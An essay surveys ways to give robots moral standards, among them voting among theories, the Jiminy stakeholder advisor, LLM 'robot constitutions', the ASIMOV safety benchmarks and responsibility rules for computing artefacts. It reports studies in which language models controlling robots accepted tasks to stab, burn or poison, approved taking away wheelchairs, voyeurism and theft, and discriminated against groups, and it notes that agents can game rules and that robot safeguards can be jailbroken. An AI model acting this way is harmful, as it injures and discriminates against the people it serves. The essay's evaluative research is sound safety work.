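Suppose the patient has refused her heart drug, and the robot can either tell her doctor or stay silent. The designers have a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which only her welfare matters, and 0.4 in a theory on which only her autonomy matters. Telling the doctor scores +10 for welfare and −20 for autonomy, and silence scores 0 on both. Telling therefore gets

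0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

and the robot stays silent, although the designers think the welfare theory is more likely to be right. That can be sensible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, many people find it better to risk a 51 percent chance of doing something slightly wrong than a 49 percent chance of committing an atrocity.

But nothing in the autonomy theory fixes the size of its units. Halving all its scores changes none of its judgements, including how much worse one violation is than another. Telling then scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2, so the robot calls the doctor, even though the patient, the theories and the credences are the same as before. The central difficulty with this method is that nobody knows how to compare scales across theories, so a designer can get the answer they want by choosing the units.

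Philosophers have suggested several remedies. If two theories both value welfare and one also values beauty, welfare can serve as a common unit, but utilitarianism and Kantianism share no such unit. Others suppose that every theory places actions on a single scale of moral importance, though it is unclear how anyone would find out where each action falls. A third remedy is to stretch or shrink each theory's scores until they have the same statistical spread. When the only options are telling and silence, this makes the difference between their scores the same size under both theories, so the robot follows the theory with a credence of 0.6 and tells.

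Rescaling can let an option that nobody would choose change the decision. Suppose the robot could also force the pill into the patient's mouth, which scores −100 for welfare, because she might choke, and −40 for autonomy. This option ranks last under both theories, but it stretches the range of welfare scores so much that, after rescaling, the welfare gap between telling and staying silent hardly counts. The robot then stays silent instead of telling. Some theories also have no numerical scores to rescale. A Kantian can say that murder and lying are both wrong without saying that murder is ten times as wrong.

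The method works best when there is a compromise. Here the robot could urge the patient to ring the doctor herself.

| Action | Welfare | Autonomy | Total | Total with autonomy scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the doctor | +10 | −20 | −2 | +2 |
| Urge her to ring the doctor | +6 | −2 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Urging her ranks first on both scales, and it stays first unless the designers shrink the autonomy scores to less than a third of their size or multiply them by more than 4.5. Although designers can't know the right scale, they can check how much the answer depends on it.

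Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should also depend on the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in one room or, in another, a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade lasts. The starting credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for a rule to go wherever someone is in immediate danger. Since the robot has little time or computing power to forecast the blockade, Szabo and Modgil multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 when scoring the insulin room. They then rescale the credences to add up to 1, which gives utilitarianism about 0.13 and the rule 0.87.

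Szabo and Modgil prove that their method can choose one action over another that every theory prefers. In one example, the insulin room beats the patient's room by 1 to 0 on one theory and by 4 to 3 on the other, but the robot still goes to the patient, by 2.61 to 2.2. They defend this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The defence is weak, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of where zero falls on each theory's scale. Subtracting 3 from both the 4 and the 3 changes neither theory's preferences, but the insulin room then wins by 1 to 0. It makes sense to trust a forecast less when the robot is bad at forecasting, but it would be safer to do so by lowering the estimate of how many lives the insulin will save and leaving the credences alone. The work consists of proofs and worked examples, and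 no robot has used the method.

### Following the most credible theory

Designers can avoid comparing scales by following only the theory they think most likely to be true. In the medicine case this is the welfare theory, so the robot tells the doctor. Real robots built on a single theory in effect work this way, though their builders rarely chose the theory by asking how likely it was to be true.

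Under this method, the size of the stakes doesn't affect the robot's choice. If telling scored −2,000,000 on the autonomy theory instead of −20, the robot would still tell. The choice also depends on how the designers count theories. Suppose the welfare theory comes in two versions, which differ in how they compare pain with length of life, and the designers have a credence of 0.3 in each. The autonomy theory, at 0.4, is then the most credible, so the robot stays silent, even though telling scores better on both versions of the welfare theory.

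Choosing the action most likely to be right would solve that problem, because telling would still have a 0.6 probability of being right. But this rule also ignores the stakes, and it can rank one action above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended following one's favourite theory in 2014 but abandoned that view in 2022. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that following one's favourite theory can lead to a series of choices with a worse expected result than another available series, according to every theory the person finds at all credible.

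*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that uses a ranking of theories instead of credences, and tests it on the case of the stolen insulin. Stakeholders supply the ranking, which may include ties. The planner checks each possible outcome of an action for regret. An outcome is regrettable if it violates a theory and a different action could have avoided the violation and was less likely to violate the theory from the start. The planner picks the action with the lowest probability of regret. For example, a company that made a beauty product would regret missing the chance to develop a lifesaving drug, but a company that tried to develop the drug and failed would have nothing to regret. A ranking needs no common unit, but it also means that a huge loss under a low-ranked theory can't outweigh a trivial one under a theory ranked above it.

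### A moral parliament

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an approach he had been developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely one thinks the theory is to be right, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The action with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each action's chance equal to its share of the votes. This is meant to stop the majority from ignoring everyone else.

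Bargaining is most useful when there are many decisions. The delegates for autonomy might let the robot call the doctor about the heart drug if it keeps quiet about the vitamins. This assumes that one can predict what imaginary delegates would agree to, which is hard.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tried two voting systems for settling disagreements between moral theories. They tested them on software agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. Under Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes, and a separate learning program for each theory casts them for or against the available actions. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total.

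Nash voting was bad at producing compromises. In one test the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or let it hit a larger group. The utilitarian program favoured pushing and the deontological one favoured doing nothing. The agent practically never took the middle course of diverting the trolley, because whichever theory had slightly more credence got its first choice. In a simpler test with a single decision, the number of people on the track made no difference, since each program used all its votes however little was at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, without knowing how serious the second would be, the programs began to save votes for it, and the number of people began to affect the decision. A care robot that used Nash voting for a single refusal would call the doctor itself and never urge the patient to call.

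The other system, variance voting, prevents such tactics by calculating votes directly from each theory's scores, after rescaling the scores to the same spread. It found the compromise and took account of the number of people. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever choose, the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. They relate this to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It implies that a voting system without an element of chance can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter decides everything.

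The tests took place only in simulation. Ecoffet and Lehman also left the credences to the designer or to a survey, so someone still has to decide how much weight each theory gets.

### Voting with learned preferences

People can vote instead of theories. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, published a voting system for driverless cars that used answers from 1.3 million visitors to that website. It has four steps:

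1. Collect each visitor's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model to them that estimates how much weight the visitor gives to features such as the victims' number and age.
3. Average all the models into a single one.
4. When a new dilemma arises, score each outcome with the averaged model and choose the best.

The slow work happens in advance, so a car could apply the result instantly. The team tested the system on data, not on a road.

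The method assumes that the choices people make on a website carry over to situations they never saw. Szabo and Modgil give a case where this may fail. Visitors who have to choose between killing three pedestrians and crashing head-on into a tunnel wall may choose the wall. In a real tunnel, the car might be able to scrape along the wall instead, possibly hurting its passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian. Visitors never voted on that option, and when it is available, sacrificing the passenger may be more than morality requires.

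Averaging can also be hard on minorities. Suppose ten residents of a care home share a robot. Seven want it to tell families when residents refuse medicine, and three object. If each supporter's preference has a strength of +2 and each objector's −4, the average is (14 − 12) / 10 = +0.2, so the robot tells all ten families. The three objectors lose every time the question comes up, and they can't trade votes as they could in a parliament. If they objected at −5 each, the average would be −0.1 and the robot would tell no families, so three people would overrule seven. The result depends on comparing how strongly different people feel, which brings back the problem of scales.

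A private matter like this doesn't need a vote, because the robot can follow each resident's own wishes. A car at a crossing can't follow each person's wishes, so a minority there needs protection that a vote can't remove, such as Germany's ban on distinguishing people by age.

### Jiminy and its stakeholders

Voting leaves out the reasons for people's opinions. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a program that compares those reasons, named after the cricket who advises Pinocchio. Stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the legal system can't be on call for every machine, so they write down their rules in advance, and a small program called an "avatar" argues on behalf of each.

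In the original version, a fixed ranking of values settled any conflict. The example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. Under his parents' rules, the house should tell them and not the police, but under the law it should alert the police. With legality ranked highest, the house calls the police under one way of doing the calculation.

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, dropped the fixed ranking. The newer Jiminy goes through up to four steps and can stop as soon as no conflict is left:

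1. It works out what each stakeholder's rules recommend on their own.
2. It puts all the arguments together and checks which ones defeat which. An argument stands if every argument that defeats it is itself defeated.
3. It merges the rules, so that a fact established under one stakeholder's rules can trigger a rule written by another.
4. It applies rules of its own about which stakeholder has priority in this kind of situation.

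The third step can find a solution that no stakeholder had thought of. Suppose the patient's rule is that the robot must keep her refusals private. The doctor's rules are that two missed doses of the heart drug count as a serious danger, and that the robot must report serious dangers. These arguments defeat each other, so the second step ends in a tie. Suppose also that the law permits a carer to break confidentiality in serious danger, but doesn't define the term. Once Jiminy merges the rules, the doctor's definition triggers the law's permission. That permission defeats the patient's rule, so the robot calls. The robot can then explain its choice by listing the arguments on each side and what defeated them.

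Merging can also create new conflicts. In the main example in *The Jiminy Advisor*, a smart speaker picks up signs of a grave danger to society, and the rules conflict over whether it should protect the household's privacy, report the danger or collect more data without permission. The third step resolves none of this and adds a conflict between data protection law and collecting data without permission. The fourth step resolves the conflicts with rules that put the law ahead of the household and the manufacturer, so the speaker reports the danger. Liao and colleagues take those priority rules as given. Whoever writes them decides the hardest cases, so Jiminy leaves open who should be in charge.

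Another weakness of Jiminy is that a permission always defeats a duty, because permissions are supposed to express exceptions. The priority rules in the fourth step don't change this. A manufacturer could therefore defeat the patient's privacy rule by writing itself a permission to share her data. The stakeholders' rules are public, so others could object, but only if they read them. If a conflict remains after all four steps, one option Liao and colleagues mention is letting the machine choose freely among its available actions. That might be acceptable for a speaker, but it would be a bad default for a robot that can lift a patient.

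The examples in *The Jiminy Advisor* are worked out on paper. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, used a modified Jiminy to train software agents in simulated taxi worlds. His version penalises the agent during training for breaking any rule that still stands after the stakeholders' arguments, rather than approving actions in advance. In one example, a rule forbids stopping on the road, but the taxi company's avatar argues for an exception for taxis. The exception lapses if the taxi is off duty, and the law's avatar removes it if there is a parking space nearby. If the arguments about a rule end in a tie, a ranking of stakeholders decides, and if that doesn't settle it, the agent may ignore the rule.

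Alcaraz also describes how such systems can go wrong. Stakeholders may withhold rules that would reveal trade secrets or help their opponents. An agent may learn to game the rules, for instance by creating a situation in which a rule no longer applies.

### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about moral theory often agree about particular cases. In the 1970s an American national commission drew up ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for it, recalled that its members came from very different backgrounds and mostly agreed on what researchers should be allowed to do, but disagreed much more about why.

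The makers of a robot could take one job, such as reminding patients about medicine, and collect the situations that come up in it. They would ask patients, nurses and doctors what the robot should do in each situation, without asking for a theory. The answers that everyone shares would become the robot's rules, which it could follow without a moral theory, and a human would handle the rest. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept the rule "never trick a patient into taking a pill", the utilitarian because trickery would make patients stop trusting robots and the Kantian because it treats the patient merely as a means.

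This assumes the job stays narrow. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue that explicit rules work best in limited domains, where designers can predict the situations and verify the system before anyone uses it. They describe one program that has a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and chooses the action that violates them least. People in one field can agree on such a ranking without agreeing on what makes harm bad.

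People who agree on a general rule may still disagree about what it means. Charisi and colleagues point out that a program can usually implement only one clear interpretation of a general term. A doctor and a patient may both accept the rule "call for help in an emergency", but the doctor means two missed doses and the patient means a heart attack. They may find this out only when the programmer asks for details. The group that agreed may also have left someone out, such as the patient's daughter.

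Even so, this is the most practical of these methods for a care robot, and it has come closest to real use. The Andersons' reminder robot already relied on cases where ethicists agreed. The method helps less with cars, because the German commission looked for agreement on whether the number of people harmed should count and found none.

### Asking a human

When ethical theories or stakeholders disagree, a robot could leave the decision to a person. The delay is worthwhile only if the person is likely to decide better. Suppose the robot would choose badly in 30 percent of such cases and a nurse in 10 percent, and that a bad choice does 10 units of harm. Asking the nurse then prevents 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of harm on average. If each minute of delay does 0.1 units of harm, the robot can wait up to 20 minutes before the delay does more harm than asking prevents. If the patient is choking and each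 second does 1 unit of harm, that limit falls to two seconds, so the robot has to act without the nurse.

Asking for guidance can also reveal the information the robot is deciding whether to share. If a robot asks a doctor whether it should tell him that a patient refused a pill, he learns of the refusal from the question. The robot would have to ask the patient instead, or someone she had chosen in advance for such questions.

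When a robot has no time to ask, its fallback matters a great deal. Liao and colleagues suggest that Jiminy could work to a deadline in a self-driving car and use the best recommendation it has reached by then. But in their smart speaker example, Jiminy would still face a conflict if it ran out of time before the fourth step. Engineers often make doing nothing the fallback, but that isn't neutral. In the medicine case, a robot that does nothing follows the autonomy theory's recommendation, even if its designers think the welfare theory is more likely to be right.

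If the patient and her doctor agree in advance on a plan for when she refuses a drug, the plan should also cover urgent cases.

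## How are moral standards given to robots run by language models?

The methods described so far all require a designer to turn ethics into something a program can process, such as formulas, scores or votes. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists who said in 2009 that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed this obstacle. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text, and many can now also take in pictures and video.

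A language model can plan a robot's actions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how Google's planning model watches live video, breaks a request into steps and hands each step to a second model, which turns images and words into motor commands. In one demonstration, it directs Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch popcorn. Because the planner accepts ordinary language, anyone can give the robot a rule by writing it as a sentence.

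### Rules in plain English

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave robots written rules in AutoRT, a system it described in January 2024. A language model proposed tasks based on a robot's surroundings, then checked them against a "Robot Constitution" that the researchers had written by hand. Some rules adapted Asimov's laws. Others ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, or described the robot's body, such as its having only one arm. The researchers did not rely on the rules alone when they ran up to 20 robots at a time in office buildings. The robots stopped if the force on their joints grew too high, and a human with an off switch kept them in sight.

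A ban on sharp objects is fine for a robot that is only gathering practice data, but it would make a kitchen robot nearly useless. Sermanet's team, also at Google DeepMind, wanted constitutions that could tell a good use of a knife from a bad one. Their check works like this:

1. Someone gives the robot an instruction, such as to leave the kitchen while the stove is on.
2. A language model receives the constitution, a picture of the scene, a description of the robot's role (here, a chef with a customer waiting) and the instruction.
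3. It answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. If so, the check counts the instruction as undesirable.
4. It gives a reason, names the rule and suggests a remedy, in this case turning off the stove first.

The team proposes running the check on a separate, protected system between the robot's planner and its motors, which is where Arkin put his ethical governor. They have not built the whole system, but they tried the check over a video link. The model gave a violation score of 0 percent for using a knife on a banana and 92 percent when there was a hand on the chopping board instead.

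In another trial, it objected to cutting a banana because the constitution protected fragile items, a mistake no theorem prover would make. It also objected to cutting an egg, on the ground that an egg is a living thing. The researchers don't count the second objection as an error, because some people think using animals for food is wrong.

### From hospital reports to test questions

To find out how often such judgements match people's, Sermanet and colleagues created the ASIMOV benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Most of them come from three sources:

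- **Pictures.** The team took video frames of ordinary homes and offices. A language model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made it. The language model then wrote several contexts for each new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the dinner table.
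- **Injuries.** About 100 American hospitals report what brings people to their emergency departments. Starting from more than 338,000 cases from 2023, the model imagined the moments before an accident. In one, a woman of 68 is about to climb on a chair to reach a shelf, and the instruction is to stand on its very edge.
- **Dilemmas.** The model recalled hard choices from science fiction and invented others by looking for situations in which a rule fails.

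This produced nearly three million instructions. Humans labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. A constitution's score is the percentage of these labels that a model reproduces when it uses that constitution.

When the language model invented a dangerous scene, it also wrote rules to prevent the harm, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The most successful way to combine thousands of these rules was to go through them one at a time and add each one to a list only if the list did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

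The team then had the model amend the rules by repeatedly inventing a situation in which following a rule would be wrong and writing an amendment to deal with it. For example, a robot that obeys Asimov's ban on injuring humans might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model added that the robot should minimise harm.

### What the scores mean

The published scores are averages of two tests. In the ordinary test, the model applied the constitution. In the reversed test, the researchers told it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still strictly following the constitution. They did this to separate the effect of the rules from what the model had learned in training. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

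| Constitution | Characters | Ordinary | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine rules from Anthropic, the maker of Claude | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

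The 84.3 percent is the highest average. Amendment improved the generated rules but lowered the average for Asimov's laws, to 67.7 percent after ten rounds.

The ordinary column matters most for a robot in normal use, and the gains there are small. The best constitution in the table scored about four points higher than no constitution, but the comparison is uneven because the model without one was asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was desirable. The 32 generated rules did worse than no rules until the model had amended them. A constitution that said only "Do no harm" scored 86.3 percent, within two points of one as long as a short novel. With so few human labels, a gap of that size could be chance. The team also compared 339 constitutions, and the top score among so many tends to overstate how good the winning constitution is.

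Long constitutions do much better in the reversed test. The researchers think this is because specific rules leave less to interpretation. A model can tell whether a robot has left a fenced area without any idea of good and evil, whereas "do no harm" depends on what the model thinks harm is. But a constitution of 300,000 characters slows the robot down, and hardly anyone would read it. The researchers prefer a shorter one for practical use, such as a 17,000-character constitution that averaged 81.7 percent.

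### Knowing what is dangerous

Later versions of the benchmark concern physical danger more than desirability. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) asked models what injury was likely, how severe it would be and whether an action would make it more or less likely. Five people answered each question to provide the correct answers, and the researchers discarded cases on which the five disagreed too much. Because the questions mostly have factual answers, the benchmark is a better safety test but reveals less about anyone's moral standards.

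The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury from a written description more than 90 percent of the time, but did worse with video. They did worst at applying a rule about the robot's own body to a picture. For instance, a model was told that the robot could lift 10 kg with each arm and had to point to the objects the robot could safely pick up. Even the best model broke the rule in 38.6 percent of cases.

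A constitution cannot make up for a model that misunderstands what it is looking at, but newer models have improved. ER 2, released in July 2026, beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby, according to Hansen and Xu. It also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. It is less good at judging how much of a job is done. Shown a frame of video, it correctly identified which fifth of the task the frame came from 57.4 percent of the time, more often than its competitors.

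Google released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, along with ER 2. It tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *EmbodiSafety* (2026) makes a similar change, arguing that a verdict of "accept" or "refuse" is not enough to judge how a robot handles risk. It also tests the robot's choice between recovering by itself and letting a human take over. This is an improvement especially for home robots, because a robot that correctly refuses to force a pill on a patient still has to decide what to do next.

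*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google's latest robot model, released on 10 November 2026, as safer and more dexterous than earlier ones. People can get round the moral rules given to such models, although *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 99.5 percent resistance to such attempts for one current Google model.

### Tasks the models accepted

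A model that can recognise a danger may still cause it when told to. In September 2026, a group called Robocurve let three AI models control real robot arms and told them to carry out five hazardous tasks. Two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were recent general-purpose ones. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. If every model attempted every task equally often, that model refused that task in all 20 of its attempts, and the other combinations of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials.

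A trial without a refusal is not necessarily one in which the arm did harm. Even so, Popular AI is right to conclude that refusals are a weak barrier and that the machinery needs its own physical limits. Such tests are also becoming quick to repeat. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a similar test of six models on a two-armed robot, using software that takes three to eight hours to evaluate each additional model. A hospital about to buy robots could reasonably ask for such a test.

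A 2025 study by Andrew Hundt and colleagues covered a wider range of wrongs. They questioned several language models as if the models were directing robots, without using a physical robot. Every model approved an instruction to take away someone's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. Several judged it acceptable or feasible to frighten office workers with a kitchen knife, photograph people in the shower without their consent or steal credit card details. The models also discriminated, labelling people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". One proposed that a robot should show disgust towards Christians, Muslims and Jews.

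Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. The older models' discrimination still shows a limit of the constitution check, which considers one instruction at a time. If a robot receptionist is to ask a visitor for identification, a model would have little reason to reject that instruction on its own. It is wrong if the robot asks only Roma visitors, but no one can discover this without comparing how it treats different people. A maker could test for this by changing only the description of the visitor, as Hundt's team did.

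### Which theory does a constitution express?

The robot constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues tested draw on every family of ethical theory. A constitution resembles deontology in that it is mostly a list of things to do and not to do. The amendment telling Asimov's robot to minimise harm is consequentialist. The two-line "Good Person" constitution depends on the model's own idea of goodness, much as virtue ethics depends on an exemplar. After one amendment, it scored 88.8 percent in the ordinary test, higher than the constitution with the best average scored in that test.

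The mixture arose because a constitution scored well if it led to the same verdicts as the human labels, whatever theory its rules came from. The Andersons' method also learned from verdicts on cases, but it produced a short rule with visible scores. How a language model weighs one sentence against another is hard to inspect, and the explanation it generates afterwards may not be what produced the answer. Sermanet and colleagues warn against choosing a constitution only because it agrees with people most often. One that aims to maximise the benefit to humanity might score well and still lead a robot to treat some individuals badly.

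The case of the elderly woman who refuses her heart drug shows how much a constitution can leave undecided. One of the generated constitutions has rules to respect people's privacy, to obtain consent before acting and to communicate concerns to the appropriate personnel. Its first rule is always to prioritise the safety and well-being of humans. That seems to favour calling the nurse, unless being overruled in her own home is also bad for the woman's well-being. The model could classify both calling the nurse and keeping quiet as violations. The choice then depends on what well-being includes, which the constitution doesn't specify.

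### Whose judgements are they?

In the main text of their paper, Sermanet and colleagues do not identify the people who labelled the instructions. They say only that several people voted where opinions might differ. They do not claim to have found everyone's morality, and they do not advocate a universal constitution. They recommend that a hospital or factory collect judgements from the people its robots will affect, and then edit the rules by hand. One generated rule forbade the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes, though a clinic might want it.

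Google's models generated nearly everything in the benchmark except the labels and a few pictures, including the dangers, the instructions, the rules, and the cases used to amend the rules. Gemini then judged whether each instruction broke the rules. A danger that Gemini failed to generate would probably be missing from both the constitution and the test, so the test could not detect the omission.

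The reversed test gives a rough idea of how much a robot's moral standards come from its model. When the researchers reversed the model's values, its agreement with people fell by 50 points without a constitution, by 20 with Asimov's laws and by only 7 with the constitution with the best average. So a robot maker who adds a few high-minded rules still relies heavily on the model company's idea of what is good.

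Those companies have written rules of their own. Google DeepMind (2026) makes ER 2 available to other businesses under its terms of use. OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec" and Anthropic a constitution for Claude, both written mainly for chatbots and software agents. They matter for robots because people now connect the same models to robot arms. Under both documents, a business that builds on the model can adjust its behaviour within the developer's limits, and the user can adjust it within the business's limits. In a care robot, the business would be the robot's maker and the user would usually be the patient, whose wishes would generally rank below those of the developer and the maker. However, Anthropic's constitution forbids businesses to turn Claude against a user's basic interests.

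In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind tells people who want to try its robot models that they are responsible for using them safely, and that it has not tested the models on every kind of robot. Making users responsible is fair when the danger comes from a particular machine, such as an arm that is too strong, but less fair when it comes from values the model learned in training, because the robot's maker can neither properly inspect nor change them.

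The maker can leave the model less to interpret. *ARC* (2026) argues that passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. In the woman's home, the maker could settle most of that by adding the plan she agreed with her doctor to the constitution, which would take a few sentences. Like the rule about the fence, such instructions hardly depend on anyone's idea of goodness, and she can read them herself. The maker would still have to test whether the robot obeys them, including when the daughter asks it directly whether her mother has taken her pills.

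## Should robots be regulated like ordinary computing artefacts?

Even a robot with carefully written rules will sometimes hurt someone, and somebody then has to answer for it. One proposal is that robots need no moral category of their own. A care robot, on this view, is a computing artefact like a web page, a pacemaker or the software in a lift, so its makers and users should have the same duties as those of anything else that runs a program. Bryson and Kime give the general reason in *Just an Artifact*. They accept that AI brings dangers, but think these are the same in kind as the dangers of other things people make, such as factories, advertising and weapons.

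The proposal also lets a court decide who should pay for the damage without first deciding what a robot is.

### Five rules for anything that runs a program

In March 2010, a workshop of philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and practitioners began drafting a short statement about responsibility for computer systems. The computer scientist Keith Miller led the work. A year later, Miller (2011) reported in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* that 50 people had helped write it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012) print the five rules of version 27 in a longer article with the same main title. Here are the rules, shortened and each applied to the elderly woman's medicine robot.

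1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with one another and with those who knowingly use it. For the medicine robot, they include its engineers, the company that supplied its language model and the care agency that installed it. All of them could foresee that a patient would sometimes refuse a pill.
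2. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so nobody's part shrinks because more people join in. Each person answers for the effects she could reasonably foresee. If the engineers know that the robot confuses two similar pill packets, they can't excuse themselves by saying that a nurse should have checked.
3. People who knowingly use an artefact are responsible for that use. If the daughter secretly sets the robot to report on her mother, she is responsible for the spying.
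4. Acting responsibly requires a reasonable effort to take account of the sociotechnical system around the artefact. Before the agency relies on the robot's calls to a nurse, it has to find out whether anyone answers that number at night.
5. Nobody who designs, deploys, promotes or evaluates an artefact should deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or the system around it. A brochure that promises a robot that "cares", and doesn't mention who hears about refused pills, breaks this rule.

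The third rule applies only to people who knowingly use an artefact. In 2010 several financial companies cut ties with the website WikiLeaks, and WikiLeaks supporters installed a program that helped flood the companies' websites with traffic. Attackers normally plant such programs on people's computers in secret. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold the supporters responsible because they chose to take part, but not the owner of a secretly infected computer. By the same reasoning, a patient isn't responsible for what a hacker does with her robot.

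The second rule works well for assigning blame but not for dividing compensation. Three people can each be fully to blame for a patient's broken hip, but the patient shouldn't receive three full payments, so a court still needs a way to split the amount among them. The rules also bind only people who accept them, and a developer could sign them while still disclaiming all warranties. Grodzinsky and colleagues find it ironic that most software developers make such disclaimers, even for ordinary use of their products.

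### Law or good advice?

The five British principles of robotics, which appeared online a year after that workshop, also treat robots as artefacts that humans are responsible for. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, agrees with their general direction but objects that they mix legal duties with ethical wishes. Whether an action is legal doesn't determine whether it is right. A designer who reads that robots "should" be safe may think safety is optional, even though a court could punish her for ignoring it. Principles that mostly repeat the law also leave out ethical demands that go beyond it.

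Müller's examples are convincing. One principle tells people to comply with existing law "as far as is practicable", but nobody is allowed to obey the law only when it is practicable. Another calls robots products, but a robot that a university builds for its own research and never sells is not a product in the legal sense. The demand not to deceive is usually only ethical, though it becomes a legal duty when someone is selling something. The principle that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible refers to "the person", but several people and companies may be liable for one robot. Müller thinks the principles should first set out what the law in a particular country already requires and then list, with reasons, any further demands.

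The British group called its rules a contribution to debate, not hard-and-fast laws. That excuses some loose wording, but engineers tend to use such lists as checklists. The maker of the medicine robot needs to know that protecting the patient's health records is compulsory, while avoiding a hurt tone of voice when she says no is usually a matter of conscience.

### A safe robot on an unsafe ward

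The philosopher Paula Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, raises a different problem. A product can work perfectly and still make the place where people use it more dangerous. She imagines a robot that helps hospital patients to drink. Dehydration is common among old patients and can leave them confused, partly because they struggle to reach their cups. The robot never spills, scalds anyone or gives too much, but its success could have this effect:

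1. Patients drink more, so some of them wet the bed.
2. Busy staff fit catheters, and some patients lose control of their bladders in hospital. Few of them ever regain it.
3. These patients then need special accommodation and can't go home, so they occupy beds that others need.
4. Other patients get up at night to reach the toilet, and some of them fall.

An inspector testing the robot on a bench would not discover any of this. Boddington also points out that when a robot takes over a job, the human responsibilities attached to it move to someone else, or people overlook them. A failure once seen as a nurse's carelessness may now look like an equipment fault. Low-paid staff often do important work that managers never see. A carer who brings pills every evening may also notice that the flat is cold or that the patient has a new bruise. If a robot brings the pills instead, perhaps nobody will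 notice these things.

She wants the definition of safety to cover disruption to moral, social and psychological values as well as harm to bodies and property. That is too broad for a safety regulator, who would have to judge every change to a ward's routine. Her best example, a fall on the way to the toilet, doesn't need the broader definition because it involves ordinary physical injury. Her recommendation that roboticists and staff test a robot together in the place where it will work is good under either definition, and it is what the fourth of Miller's rules requires in practice.

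### The responsibility gap

Miller's rules hold people responsible for what they could foresee. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would make this kind of responsibility unworkable. He discusses Sony's robot dog AIBO and imagines an advanced version that adjusts its walk to make its battery last longer. It discovers that galloping saves power, gallops through the apartment and injures a small child. Its maker never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. The argument, with one step that Matthias leaves mostly unstated, runs as follows:

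1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do in light of them.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. So if it does harm because of something it has learned, neither of them is responsible.
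4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

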